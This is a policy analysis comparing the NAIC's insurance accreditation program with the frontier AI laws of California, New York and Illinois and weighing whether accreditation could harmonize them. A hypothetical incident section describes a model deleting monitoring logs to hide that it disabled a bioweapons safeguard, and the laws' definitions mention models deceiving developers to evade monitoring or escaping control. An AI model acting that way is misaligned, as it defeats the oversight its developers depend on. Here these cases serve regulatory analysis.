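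The IMF was more favorable in 2020. It described the program as rigorous and found that states had to fix problems promptly. Over the previous five years, the F Committee had ordered several states to undergo another review or report back, and each time it confirmed that they had made the expected progress. The IMF also credited a reform that took effect in 2017 with making reviewers pay more attention to the quality of a department's work, which is much of what GAO had asked for. But the IMF relied partly on regulators' self-assessments and on conversations with state supervisors, while GAO had read the working papers. The two judgments are therefore not directly comparable, and the program may have improved less than it appears.

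The IMF found large differences between states in matters that accreditation barely touches. In New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Jersey, the governor can dismiss the head of insurance regulation at will. Civil service pay limits make it hard for departments to keep skilled staff. Identical solvency statutes also don't prevent states from treating premium increases differently, as happened with long-term care insurance. Insurers that had charged too little for it asked for increases, sometimes of more than 200%, and some states allowed much larger ones than others. Policyholders in the states that allowed larger increases ended up subsidizing those elsewhere, and the smaller increases strained some insurers' solvency.

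More recent evidence is limited. Departments told GAO in 2026 that they rely on one another's work, which shows that regulators trust the system but not whether that trust is justified.

### The captive gap

Differences between states can also grow in areas that the standards leave out, and captive reinsurance was the most important case. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A life insurer sold term policies, or universal life policies with certain guarantees, and state law set the reserves it had to hold against them. Insurers thought these reserves were too high.
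2. The insurer set up a captive, which could be in another state, and transferred the liability to it through reinsurance. The insurer could then hold smaller reserves itself.
3. The captive had to satisfy only the captive law of the state where it was based. Suppose the ordinary rules required $100 million and that state accepted $70 million (both figures are invented). The group would free $30 million without owing its policyholders a dollar less.
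4. The accreditation standards for laws did not apply to captives, so the host state could offer easy terms without risking its accreditation.

Tang's data suggest that states competed for this business. The IMF describes captives as a way for insurers, with regulators' agreement, to get around reserve rules that the insurers considered uneconomic. On this account, the uniform rules helped create the problem, because states wrote demanding reserve requirements into law and then let insurers avoid them through captives, which the requirements did not cover.

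On May 26, 2015, the F Committee voted unanimously to bring some captives into the program. Donlon (2015) reported that the change would cover captives that reinsure the two kinds of life policy, variable annuities or long-term care insurance. The part on life policies took effect on January 1, 2016. A state can satisfy the life-policy part if the reinsurance deal follows an NAIC model regulation on how insurers must back their reserves for these policies. A separate standard now requires states to have rules substantially similar to that regulation.

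The fix did not cover policies that insurers had sold before 2015 and reinsured by the end of 2014. A 30-year term policy sold in 2014 runs until 2044, so some of the old arrangements could last for decades. The NAIC dealt with variable annuities through its valuation manual. For long-term care insurance, its January 2026 pamphlet gives no effective date, more than ten years after the vote.

Risk retention groups that operate as captives have their own, looser list of standards. States may let them use a different basis of accounting, and the list includes no ORSA requirement.

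The NAIC is still looking for gaps of this kind, partly by reviewing the program's scope. One of its groups is also drafting best practices for deals in which an insurer transfers blocks of policies to another company or divides itself in two. The group plans to offer them to the F Committee as a basis for new standards, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). In the case of captives, the standards came only after the practice had become common.

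### Who makes the law?

State legislators have objected to accreditation since its early years. They complain that a private association tells them which statutes to pass, then keeps changing the law after the vote by revising its manuals.

The first complaint led to resistance in the 1990s. Vermont passed a law in 1995 requiring the NAIC to report to it every year on its finances and activities and to justify each law it required for accreditation. Michigan adopted a law that would cut off state funding if the NAIC threatened the state's sovereignty. NCOIL, the association of state insurance legislators, called for the NAIC to drop the sanctions. The *Resolution on the National Association of Insurance Commissioners*, a model text from ALEC, which drafts policy for state legislatures, also calls for this. Some commissioners agreed with the critics. Michigan's acting commissioner, Patrick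 McQueen, asked whether the association belonged to the commissioners or the commissioners reported to the association.

Steven Foster, the NAIC's president in 1996, answered that the pressure on New York's legislature came from the other state legislatures, which had agreed to accreditation, not from the regulators. Those legislatures did enact the rule on examination reports, but they did so because the NAIC required it for accreditation, so his answer is somewhat circular. A better reply is that a legislature can refuse, as New York's did for more than sixteen years without obvious harm. That makes it hard to argue that the NAIC dictates statutes, though it does penalize states that refuse to enact them.

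The complaint about manuals is harder to answer, because the legislature votes only once and the manuals can be revised afterward. A single word in the law can determine whether those revisions apply. In 2004, Insurance Journal reported on a model law under which states were to use current or "comparable" NAIC materials. The NAIC changed "comparable" to "successor" in several places, and insurers' lobbyists protested that this would make whatever the NAIC wrote in the future part of the law.

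Texas has tried to keep more control. According to TALHI's *State Based Insurance Regulation in Texas*, an industry paper, a 1993 law requires the legislature to approve NAIC models before the insurance department can enforce them, and updates to the manuals must go through the department's own rulemaking. The paper concludes that incorporation by reference is not a problem there. But a resolution in the Texas Legislature, proposing to study whether the practice is constitutional, cites a Texas statute that requires the commissioner to adopt each current NAIC formula for certain reserves. Rulemaking is a weak check on those formulas if the commissioner has to adopt them.

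Maine's superintendent, Eric Cioppa, defended the practice at an NCOIL meeting in 2017. R Street Institute's *NCOIL, NAIC on collision course over delegation authority* reports that he described the material as technical guidance, not a basis for enforcement, and said each state decides how to use it. R Street, a think tank that wants the NAIC's power curbed, replied that the manuals have the force of law. R Street is right where a statute makes a manual binding. Cioppa's point that each state decides is stronger, because a legislature can always repeal the reference to a manual. However, the accreditation standards require states to make insurers follow the accounting manual, so a state that repealed its reference to that manual could lose its accreditation.

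*Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (Schwarcz, 2018) combines the two complaints. Schwarcz argues that every state constitution limits how far a legislature can delegate its powers. The NAIC is a private body, no court or agency formally reviews what it writes, and it uses accreditation to press legislatures into delegating power to it. Schwarcz accepts that striking down the arrangement could make state laws less uniform. He proposes that the states use an interstate compact (a formal agreement between states) to create an independent body that would review NAIC materials that have the force of law.

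In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down a law that incorporated standards written by the American Medical Association. The case did not concern the NAIC's manuals or accreditation, but R Street considers the scheme virtually identical to the NAIC's. One difference is that the NAIC's members are public officials, including each state's own commissioner.

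The Colorado Supreme Court's *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020) suggests that this difference may not matter much. Colorado had joined a compact whose commission sets standards for insurance policies. A state statute let life insurers refuse to pay after a suicide only during a policy's first year, while the commission's standard allowed two years. An insurer refused to pay after a policyholder died by suicide in the second year. The court held that the legislature could not give the commission power to override a statute, even though Colorado's insurance commissioner belonged to the commission and the legislature could have opted out of the standard. The NAIC had filed a brief supporting the insurer.

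The ruling covers only compacts that Congress has not approved and rules that contradict a statute. Colorado's legislature can still delegate details within a framework it has set. Most changes to the NAIC's manuals probably count as such details, because they fill in a statute without contradicting it. A manual that conflicted with a Colorado statute would be open to legal challenge, and so might one that made a major policy choice in a state with stricter limits on delegation, such as Pennsylvania.

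The IMF, by contrast, wants states to delegate more to their regulators. It found that writing a model law, getting it through every legislature and making it an accreditation standard took too long to address new risks. It suggested that each state pass one broad insurance act under which regulators could adopt NAIC models as regulations, with time for the legislature to review them. This would probably produce uniform rules faster because legislatures would no longer have to vote on each model, but legislators want to keep that vote.

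### The receivership dispute of 2007

Critics also object that the NAIC requires laws that have little to do with the program's purpose. This dispute was sharpest in 2007, over the Insurer Receivership Model Act, which governs how a commissioner takes over a failed insurer and winds it up or restores it.

NOLHGA, the life and health guaranty associations' organization, argued that the act had little to do with monitoring solvency. It also objected to requiring a new, untested and controversial model. The property and casualty guaranty funds raised similar concerns, as did NCOIL and two large insurers' associations. NCOIL's president, Alan Sanborn, wrote that the way the NAIC chose standards had been "subtly degraded" over the years, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL, NAIC Leaders Spar Over Meeting Secrecy, Accreditation Standards* (2007).

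To prevent this, NCOIL wanted a rule requiring three years of public comment and passage by 26 states before a model could become an accreditation standard. ThinkAdvisor's *Irritation With NAIC Surfaces At NCOIL Meeting* (2007) reports that Rhode Island's superintendent, Joseph Torti, responded that the program had added only four models since 1999. He added that a model few states adopted during the comment period was unlikely to become a standard anyway. But the NAIC's F Committee later approved the corporate governance standard about ten months before a 26th state had passed the act. Because optional models tend to stall at around half the states, a 26-state rule could have kept some of them out of the program permanently.

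NOLHGA had a good case based on the wording of the program's rules, which tie new standards to "solvency surveillance". But the program had never kept strictly to that purpose. The original 1989 standards included an earlier model law on rehabilitating and liquidating insurers, and today's standard 14 requires a system for paying policyholders after an insurer fails, which is the work of the guaranty associations. The program also has a good reason to cover receivership. When an insurer fails, its home state normally runs the main proceeding, so a poor receivership law there can hurt policyholders in every other state where the insurer did business.

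The NAIC won the argument over whether accreditation should cover receivership. Standard 13 now requires state law to provide a receivership scheme for insolvent insurers "as set forth in" the model act disputed in 2007. This wording is looser than the ORSA standard's because it requires a scheme without using the phrase "substantially similar", which leaves open how closely a state must follow the model's text. NOLHGA's narrower view of accreditation has also had some success since then, because the NAIC left its 2021 receivership amendments optional.

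## Where the state frontier AI laws agree and differ

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar, even though the states have no equivalent of the NAIC to tell them what the laws should have in common. California's SB 53 was signed first and is the only one in force so far. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

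### What the three laws share

The laws cover the same companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines the model's developer as "large" if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

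They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

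The main duty is for large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages risks from models it uses internally. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics in the same order. New York's wording is slightly different. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. This might let New York object to a vague framework that California would accept.

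None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for not following them. The developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so they resemble an insurer's ORSA summary more closely than the published framework does.

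Every frontier developer, large or small, has to publish basic information about each new model and report "critical safety incidents". None of the three laws requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. Without actual harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

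The laws also share an apparent gap in enforcement. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to report.

### Where they differ

The table compares the main provisions. New York's column describes the act as amended in March 2026.

| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
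| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
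| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Fee | No | A share of the cost of running the law | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except as noted above |

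The largest difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

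The Illinois act requires an independent auditor to report on a developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related filings. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first state mandate for independent "safety audits of frontier AI models". Fortune (2026) describes the task more accurately as reviewing whether developers comply with their own policies. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. California and New York don't require an audit, but they do require a developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks.

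California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws protect whistleblowers, but New York's does not. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what it is doing about their report. Illinois's internal reporting rules follow California's almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts them among the Illinois law's distinctive features. In court, California's law gives employees more protection. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Illinois's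 act has no such rule, though it preserves employees' rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, make large developers file a disclosure statement before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has owned that much in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. A developer without a current statement can be fined $1,000 a day.

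The states also chose different agencies, which may matter more in the long run. New York assigned its law to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance, so the official who represents New York at the NAIC will also oversee frontier developers. California and Illinois assigned emergency agencies to receive reports, and these agencies have less reason to be familiar with companies' confidential risk assessments.

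New York's office also has the broadest powers. It can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. Developers in New York could therefore face new requirements without another vote in the legislature, as insurers can when the NAIC changes its manuals. California's emergency office has a much narrower rulemaking power, which covers recognizing federal incident-reporting standards.

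### How New York's law came to follow California's

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, and the two were originally quite different. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train.

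The original text, which CounselStack reproduces, would also have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if deployment would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined an incident more broadly, too. In the bill on the New York State Legislature's website, an incident of one of the listed kinds had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which is a lower threshold than requiring an actual death or injury.

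Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that her approval depended on the legislature passing amendments, already agreed between them, that would bring the act closer to California's. Lawmakers introduced the amendments in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27. The amendments repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one.

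The new article kept the original's 72-hour deadline but dropped its ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Removing that ban, the law's strictest provision, was part of what made New York's law more like California's. Whether this was a good trade depends on whether a ban with such a general standard would have worked, which was never tested.

Illinois then took its definitions, framework and whistleblower rules largely from California. Its 72-hour deadline, ownership disclosure, fee and higher penalties for repeat violations follow New York, and its main addition is an audit requirement.

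Two apparent drafting errors show how directly states copied text from one another. New York's amending bill exempts from public-records requests the internal-use assessments that companies submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. In California's law, that duty is in the section that corresponds to New York's 1421, so New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty and kept the old cross-reference. New York and Illinois also both penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but neither act defines that term, only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer."

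Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's SB 53 adopted key elements of a report by a California expert working group. The legislature also found that the major AI companies had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. So the three states converged on a practice that the industry had started, without a model law, a committee vote or a penalty for states that did something else. The only clear pressure on a legislature came from its own governor.

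### An incident under all three laws

Suppose a large developer sells a model nationwide and also uses it internally to write software. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs the company uses to monitor the model. By 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the security team has good reason to believe that the model deleted entries to hide that it had disabled a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons. Nobody has been hurt, and the company was not running a test.

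If the company concludes that this materially increased catastrophic risk, it has a critical safety incident in all three states. It then has to report to four offices:

| Deadline | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|
| Friday, March 5, 2 p.m. | The office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Friday, March 5, 2 p.m. | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
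| Friday, March 5, 2 p.m. | The Illinois attorney general |
| Wednesday, March 17 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The states require nearly the same information in an incident report. Each report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. Each state's reporting system must also cover whether the incident involved internal use. A company could write one report and send it to all four offices, unless the agencies design forms that make this difficult.

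It is less clear when each period starts. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which here is Tuesday afternoon. New York uses the same test but also allows the 72 hours to run from a "determination" that there was an incident. If the company's lawyers did not make a formal determination until the following Monday, the company might argue that it had until Thursday, March 11. A cautious company would not rely on that argument. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the law does not define. The table assumes that the company also discovered the incident on Tuesday.

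Suppose the company also learns from the logs that someone has used the model to prepare an attack that could take place within days. All three laws then give the company 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The authority doesn't have to be the office that receives ordinary incident reports, so one call to the right agency might satisfy all three laws. The company would still be wise to file the ordinary reports.

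The public would not see these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. Anonymized information from them could appear in the states' annual reports, which begin in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. California's first annual report is due in January 2027, too early to cover this incident, so the incident could first appear in the state's next report.

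The states differ in who they can share a report with. New York's office can send it to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems to include regulators in other states. The California and Illinois laws provide for sharing with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. "State agencies" probably means only their own, in which case neither law clearly provides for sending a report to another state.

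If the company reported to none of the three states and had no earlier violations, it could owe up to $1 million in each, or $3 million in total. A second failure could cost up to $7 million, because New York and Illinois each raise their maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $7 million is 1.4% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. These figures treat each state's missing report as one violation.

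The example would change if the company had used the model only internally. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It might never cover a model built and used entirely in California, even though an internal model can be just as dangerous as one on the market.

### How much the differences matter

Most of the legal and policy commentary on these laws emphasizes their similarities. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a "common state-level regulatory model" emerging, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds signs of an "emerging consensus" around safety frameworks. The statutes do agree on the most important points. A developer can publish one framework for all three states and doesn't have to work out three definitions of catastrophic risk.

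The opposing view is that similar laws can still create a lot of duplicate work and friction. On the default schedule, a large developer would send 12 summaries of internal-use risks a year, four to each state, and they would probably be almost identical. It would also file two ownership statements on different cycles and pay two fees. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries on its own in California, but it needs the office's agreement in New York.

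For companies this large, the cost of sending the same document to several states is probably small. The different incident deadlines are also easy to manage, since a developer can report within 72 hours everywhere. Illinois's audit will cost more, but it does not duplicate anything the other states require. Duplicate reporting may be most harmful just after an incident, when the people who understand what happened are also trying to contain it, but four short reports are unlikely to take much of their time unless each office asks its own follow-up questions.

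The differences so far therefore seem tolerable. The more serious concern is that nothing keeps the laws aligned as they change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law requires it to consider federal and international thresholds but does not mention other states' thresholds. New York's office and Illinois's emergency agency will make their own recommendations in their annual reports.

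Suppose California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and New York and Illinois did not. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train would no longer be covered in California but would still have to comply in the other two states. The laws could diverge in this way even if each legislature had sensible reasons for its choice.

Promoting a single text may not be enough to make state frontier AI laws uniform. The NAIC promoted one insurance data security law, but the states that adopted it set different deadlines for reporting breaches.

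The three laws also treat future federal rules differently. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois requires its agency to designate federal rules that can stand in for the whole act, but only if they include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the act requires. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore simplify reporting in California and New York but would not qualify in Illinois. None of these provisions lets a developer comply by following another state's law.

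California's decisions about how to apply its law may influence the other states, because they copied much of the law's wording. Scott Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad. But regulators in New York and Illinois have no obligation to interpret the shared wording as California does.

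More states may adopt similar laws. CSIS includes Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 in the emerging consensus, although the American Enterprise Institute's review of enacted laws, published in late October 2026, covers only California, New York and Illinois. A fourth state would have to choose which law to match, since California allows 15 days to report an incident and requires no audit, while Illinois allows 72 hours and requires an audit every year.

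## Whether accreditation could work for frontier AI laws

An accreditation program for AI would start with one advantage, because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are already much alike. In insurance, however, the program did much of the work of making state laws alike, and it could do so because five conditions held:

1. The states had an agreed model text to enact.
2. A standing body of regulators could judge one another's laws and work.
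3. Accredited states had a benefit that other states could withdraw.
4. Companies based in each state had a reason to press the legislature to keep that benefit.
5. The standards could keep pace with the industry.

Anyone who wants to copy the program for frontier AI has to show that these conditions also hold for AI developers, or that states could create them.

### An agreed text

The states have come close to an agreed text faster than the NAIC usually does. In July 2025, *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared bills from California, New York and Michigan that still differed in basic ways. For example, California's bill covered developers that passed a computing threshold, while Michigan's covered those that had spent $100 million on training in total and $5 million on a single model. A year later, three states had enacted the same thresholds and the same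 definition of catastrophic risk.

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a fairly mild law, legislators in other states dropped their most disputed provisions and moved toward it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three laws already form a coherent compliance regime.

The obvious objection is that the states have agreed only on the easy provisions, and audits are the main example of where they differ. According to CSIS, the New York and California bills each included a requirement for outside evaluation at some point, but legislators removed it. Illinois kept its audit requirement, Michigan's pending bill would require audits, and the Massachusetts bill makes them optional. If a model law included audits, California and New York would have to pass something they have already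 rejected, but without audits it would lack the most demanding part of the Illinois act.

The NAIC can handle this kind of disagreement by classing a provision as acceptable but not required. A model law on AI could treat audits the same way. The states would then have an agreed text, but the largest difference between their laws would remain.

### Who could judge the states?

Someone also has to decide whether a state's version is close enough to the text and whether its agency does its job. No existing body does this for AI, but there are four plausible candidates.

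The agencies named in the acts are the most natural choice, since they will receive the filings. New York's superintendent of financial services already belongs to the NAIC and would know how peer review works, but the emergency agencies in California and Illinois would have to learn it.

Three members are also very few for a system of peer review. Under the NAIC's 60% rule, any two states could impose a standard on the third, while speeding up the process, which takes a three-quarters vote, would require all three. The agencies have little work to review yet, because only California's law is in force.

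A harder problem is deciding what the reviewers would measure. NAIC teams can compare a department's work with detailed handbooks on financial analysis and examinations. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation. A reviewer could check whether an office read a developer's risk summary promptly, but could not easily tell whether the office was right to be reassured by it. Reviews could still start with staffing, deadlines and the protection of confidential material, which can be checked without such a science, and then improve, as the NAIC's crude early reviews did.

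State attorneys general are plausible candidates. Every state has one, they already have a national association, and they often investigate companies jointly. In all three states, the attorney general sues for civil penalties under the frontier AI law, so a fourth state could join without creating an agency. But attorneys general mostly act after they suspect a violation, whereas accreditation concerns routine supervision. They could usefully agree on how to interpret the laws' shared wording, although judging whether another state's emergency agency has enough technical staff is further from their normal work.

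The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, drafts laws for all states to enact. It has the most experience writing such laws, but it does not seem to be working on frontier AI. Its *Study Committees* list, as of April 2026, includes a committee on state governments' own use of AI and others on neural data and children's online safety. *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a drafting committee on deed fraud, among others. None of the four acts the commission approved at its 2026 annual meeting, which the law firm Stradley Ronon summarized, concerns AI.

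The commission could write a frontier AI act, but it could not penalize a state for changing it, so someone else would have to hold states to the text. Stradley Ronon expects Pennsylvania, for example, to pass a uniform act on consumer debt judgments only with changes that satisfy a local legal aid organization.

The fourth possibility is a group of state legislators. CSIS reports that key lawmakers have already coordinated their frontier AI bills. Legislators can introduce a model law in their own states, which insurance commissioners cannot do, and nobody could accuse them of letting a private association of regulators dictate statutes. But legislators do not supervise companies, and elections would keep changing the group's membership.

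A combination seems most workable, with legislators agreeing on the text and the agencies reviewing one another's work. This would need staff and money. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so fees could perhaps fund a joint body as well, but few companies would share the cost. If six developers split an annual budget of $5 million (both figures are invented), each would pay about $830,000 a year, and the body would depend on money from a handful of companies while judging the agencies that regulate them. The NAIC also relies largely on industry fees, but it can spread them over thousands of insurers.

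### What an accredited state could lose

An insurer benefits from its home state's accreditation because other states accept that state's examination. The frontier AI laws offer developers no similar benefit. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, developers' duties apply in addition to those under any other law, and the Illinois General Assembly used the same wording. States would first have to create a benefit that they could then threaten to withdraw.

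The Illinois audit looks like the closest counterpart to an insurance examination, but state examiners examine insurers, while the Illinois act has the developer hire the auditor. An insurer can face thirty separate examinations if thirty states don't trust one another's. If Massachusetts adopted the Illinois requirement, a developer could ask one auditor to write one report for both states, whether or not anyone had accredited Illinois. Most of the duplication that accreditation prevents in insurance might therefore never arise in AI.

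Accreditation could more realistically reduce duplicate filings, though these cost little. Suppose a developer spends $20,000 (an invented figure) to prepare and file each quarterly summary of internal-use risks. The table shows what the developer would save each year if all the other states accepted a filing made in one state.

| States with the law | Summaries without recognition | Summaries with recognition | Saving | Share of $500 million in revenue |
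|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | $160,000 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | $1.52 million | 0.3% |

These savings are probably overestimated, because a company would not write the same summary from scratch for each state. The table also shows that the benefit becomes noticeable only when many states have passed the law, but the program is supposed to persuade them to pass it. The NAIC did not face this problem because the states were already examining insurers when it began accrediting them.

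States could instead offer one another information. Accredited offices could share incident reports and risk summaries, and a state that lost accreditation would lose access to them. The NAIC set a precedent for such sharing in its standards, where it expects a department to have the authority to share confidential information with other regulators, protect what it receives, and show that it is willing to share.

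This would give a state with no AI companies something to lose, because a model sold nationwide can harm its residents too. The penalty would have to exclude urgent warnings, since no sensible regulator would withhold a warning of an imminent attack from a neighboring state to punish its legislature. The penalty would also matter more to officials than to legislators, who would never see most of the reports. Still, access to the reports is a more promising benefit than saved paperwork.

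### Few states have a developer

In insurance, the pressure on a legislature comes from companies in its own state. Frontier developers are too few and too geographically concentrated for this to work in most states. Bommasani and colleagues describe California as home to many of the leading AI companies. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold as of May 2026, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom publish how much computing they use. Even with a dozen such developers, though, most states would have none.

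AI developers also lack the incentive insurers have to push states to meet a standard. Ohio's insurers have a reason to ask for a better insurance law if the current one falls short, but no developer suffers if Ohio passes no frontier AI law. A developer in San Francisco has one fewer agency to deal with, and if it lobbies in Ohio at all, it will probably ask the legislature to do nothing.

If a state is going to legislate anyway, developers may still prefer that it copy SB 53 faithfully, much as mutual insurers preferred faithful copies of the ORSA act. This preference could help keep new laws alike, but it doesn't depend on accreditation, and it gives an uninterested legislature no reason to pass a law.

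The penalty would put the most pressure on California. If other states stopped accepting California's filings, some of the state's most prominent companies would have more paperwork and could complain to its legislators. That pressure could be valuable because California's law matters most for models that a company builds and uses only there, which New York's act may not reach. But the other states would have to be willing to penalize the state whose text they copied. New York's long holdout in insurance also suggests that a large state with a valuable industry can hold out despite the penalty.

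### A floor without a ceiling

Insurance regulators created accreditation because they feared weak law in an insurer's home state, whereas AI developers mostly complain about having to follow several laws at once. The technology trade association CCIA wrote that the California bill and New York's original one had similar aims but could create "a plethora of compliance questions". Bommasani and colleagues also consider harmonization across states critical to reducing the burden on developers, though they want states to keep trying new policies.

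Accreditation would address the regulators' fear much better than the developers' complaint. It sets a minimum, and states that exceed it stay accredited, so a state could still adopt stricter rules than others. For example, developers now set their own standards for their safety frameworks. A pending New York bill, S10456, would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for those frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the summary on the New York State Senate's website.

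Suppose the three states had an accreditation program based on the text they now share, and New York then passed S10456. New York would still meet every standard and stay accredited, but its law would be less like the other two than before. A developer whose framework was acceptable in California and Illinois might have to rewrite it for New York.

The program could adopt a standard that forbids accredited states to add duties of their own. Illinois would then have to repeal its audit requirement or fail accreditation immediately. Other legislatures would have to give up the power to respond to new risks in return for a small saving to companies based mostly in California. Few would be likely to agree, and any that did could reverse their decision in the next session. Illinois kept Chicago from adding its own rules by reserving AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but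 an association of states has no such power over its members.

People who worry more about catastrophic risk than about compliance costs may see an advantage in setting a minimum standard without a maximum. A dangerous model can harm people far from the state that regulates its developer, as an insolvent insurer can, so a reliable minimum has some value even if states exceed it in different ways. It would also make it harder for a legislature to quietly weaken its law under pressure from a local company. But it would not give developers the single set of rules they want.

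### One filing for several states

Developers would gain more if states accepted one another's filings. No one seems to have published a proposal for this, or for states to accredit one another's AI regulators. The closest clauses in the frontier AI laws, which Morrison Foerster describes, let a state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Virginia and Connecticut have also enacted laws on independent verification organizations, but these organizations check AI systems, not state regulators.

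The federal clauses could supply much of the wording for a stronger design. In New York, a developer has to declare that it will follow the federal rule, and complying with that rule then counts as complying with New York's. A legislature could extend the clause to the laws of accredited states. The system might work as follows:

1. Each large developer registers with an accredited state, which becomes its lead state.
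2. The developer files its incident reports, internal-use summaries and any required audit report there.
3. The lead state forwards them to the other accredited states, which accept them in place of separate filings.
4. Officials from the other states regularly review the lead state's law, staff and handling of reports.
5. If a state loses accreditation, the others stop accepting filings made there. The developer then has to register elsewhere or file in every state.

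If developers could choose any lead state, they might choose the most lenient one, as life insurers did with captives. The federal clauses protect against this by requiring the federal rule to be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If states applied the same test to each other's rules, California could accept a report filed under New York's 72-hour deadline, but New York could not accept one filed under California's 15-day deadline.

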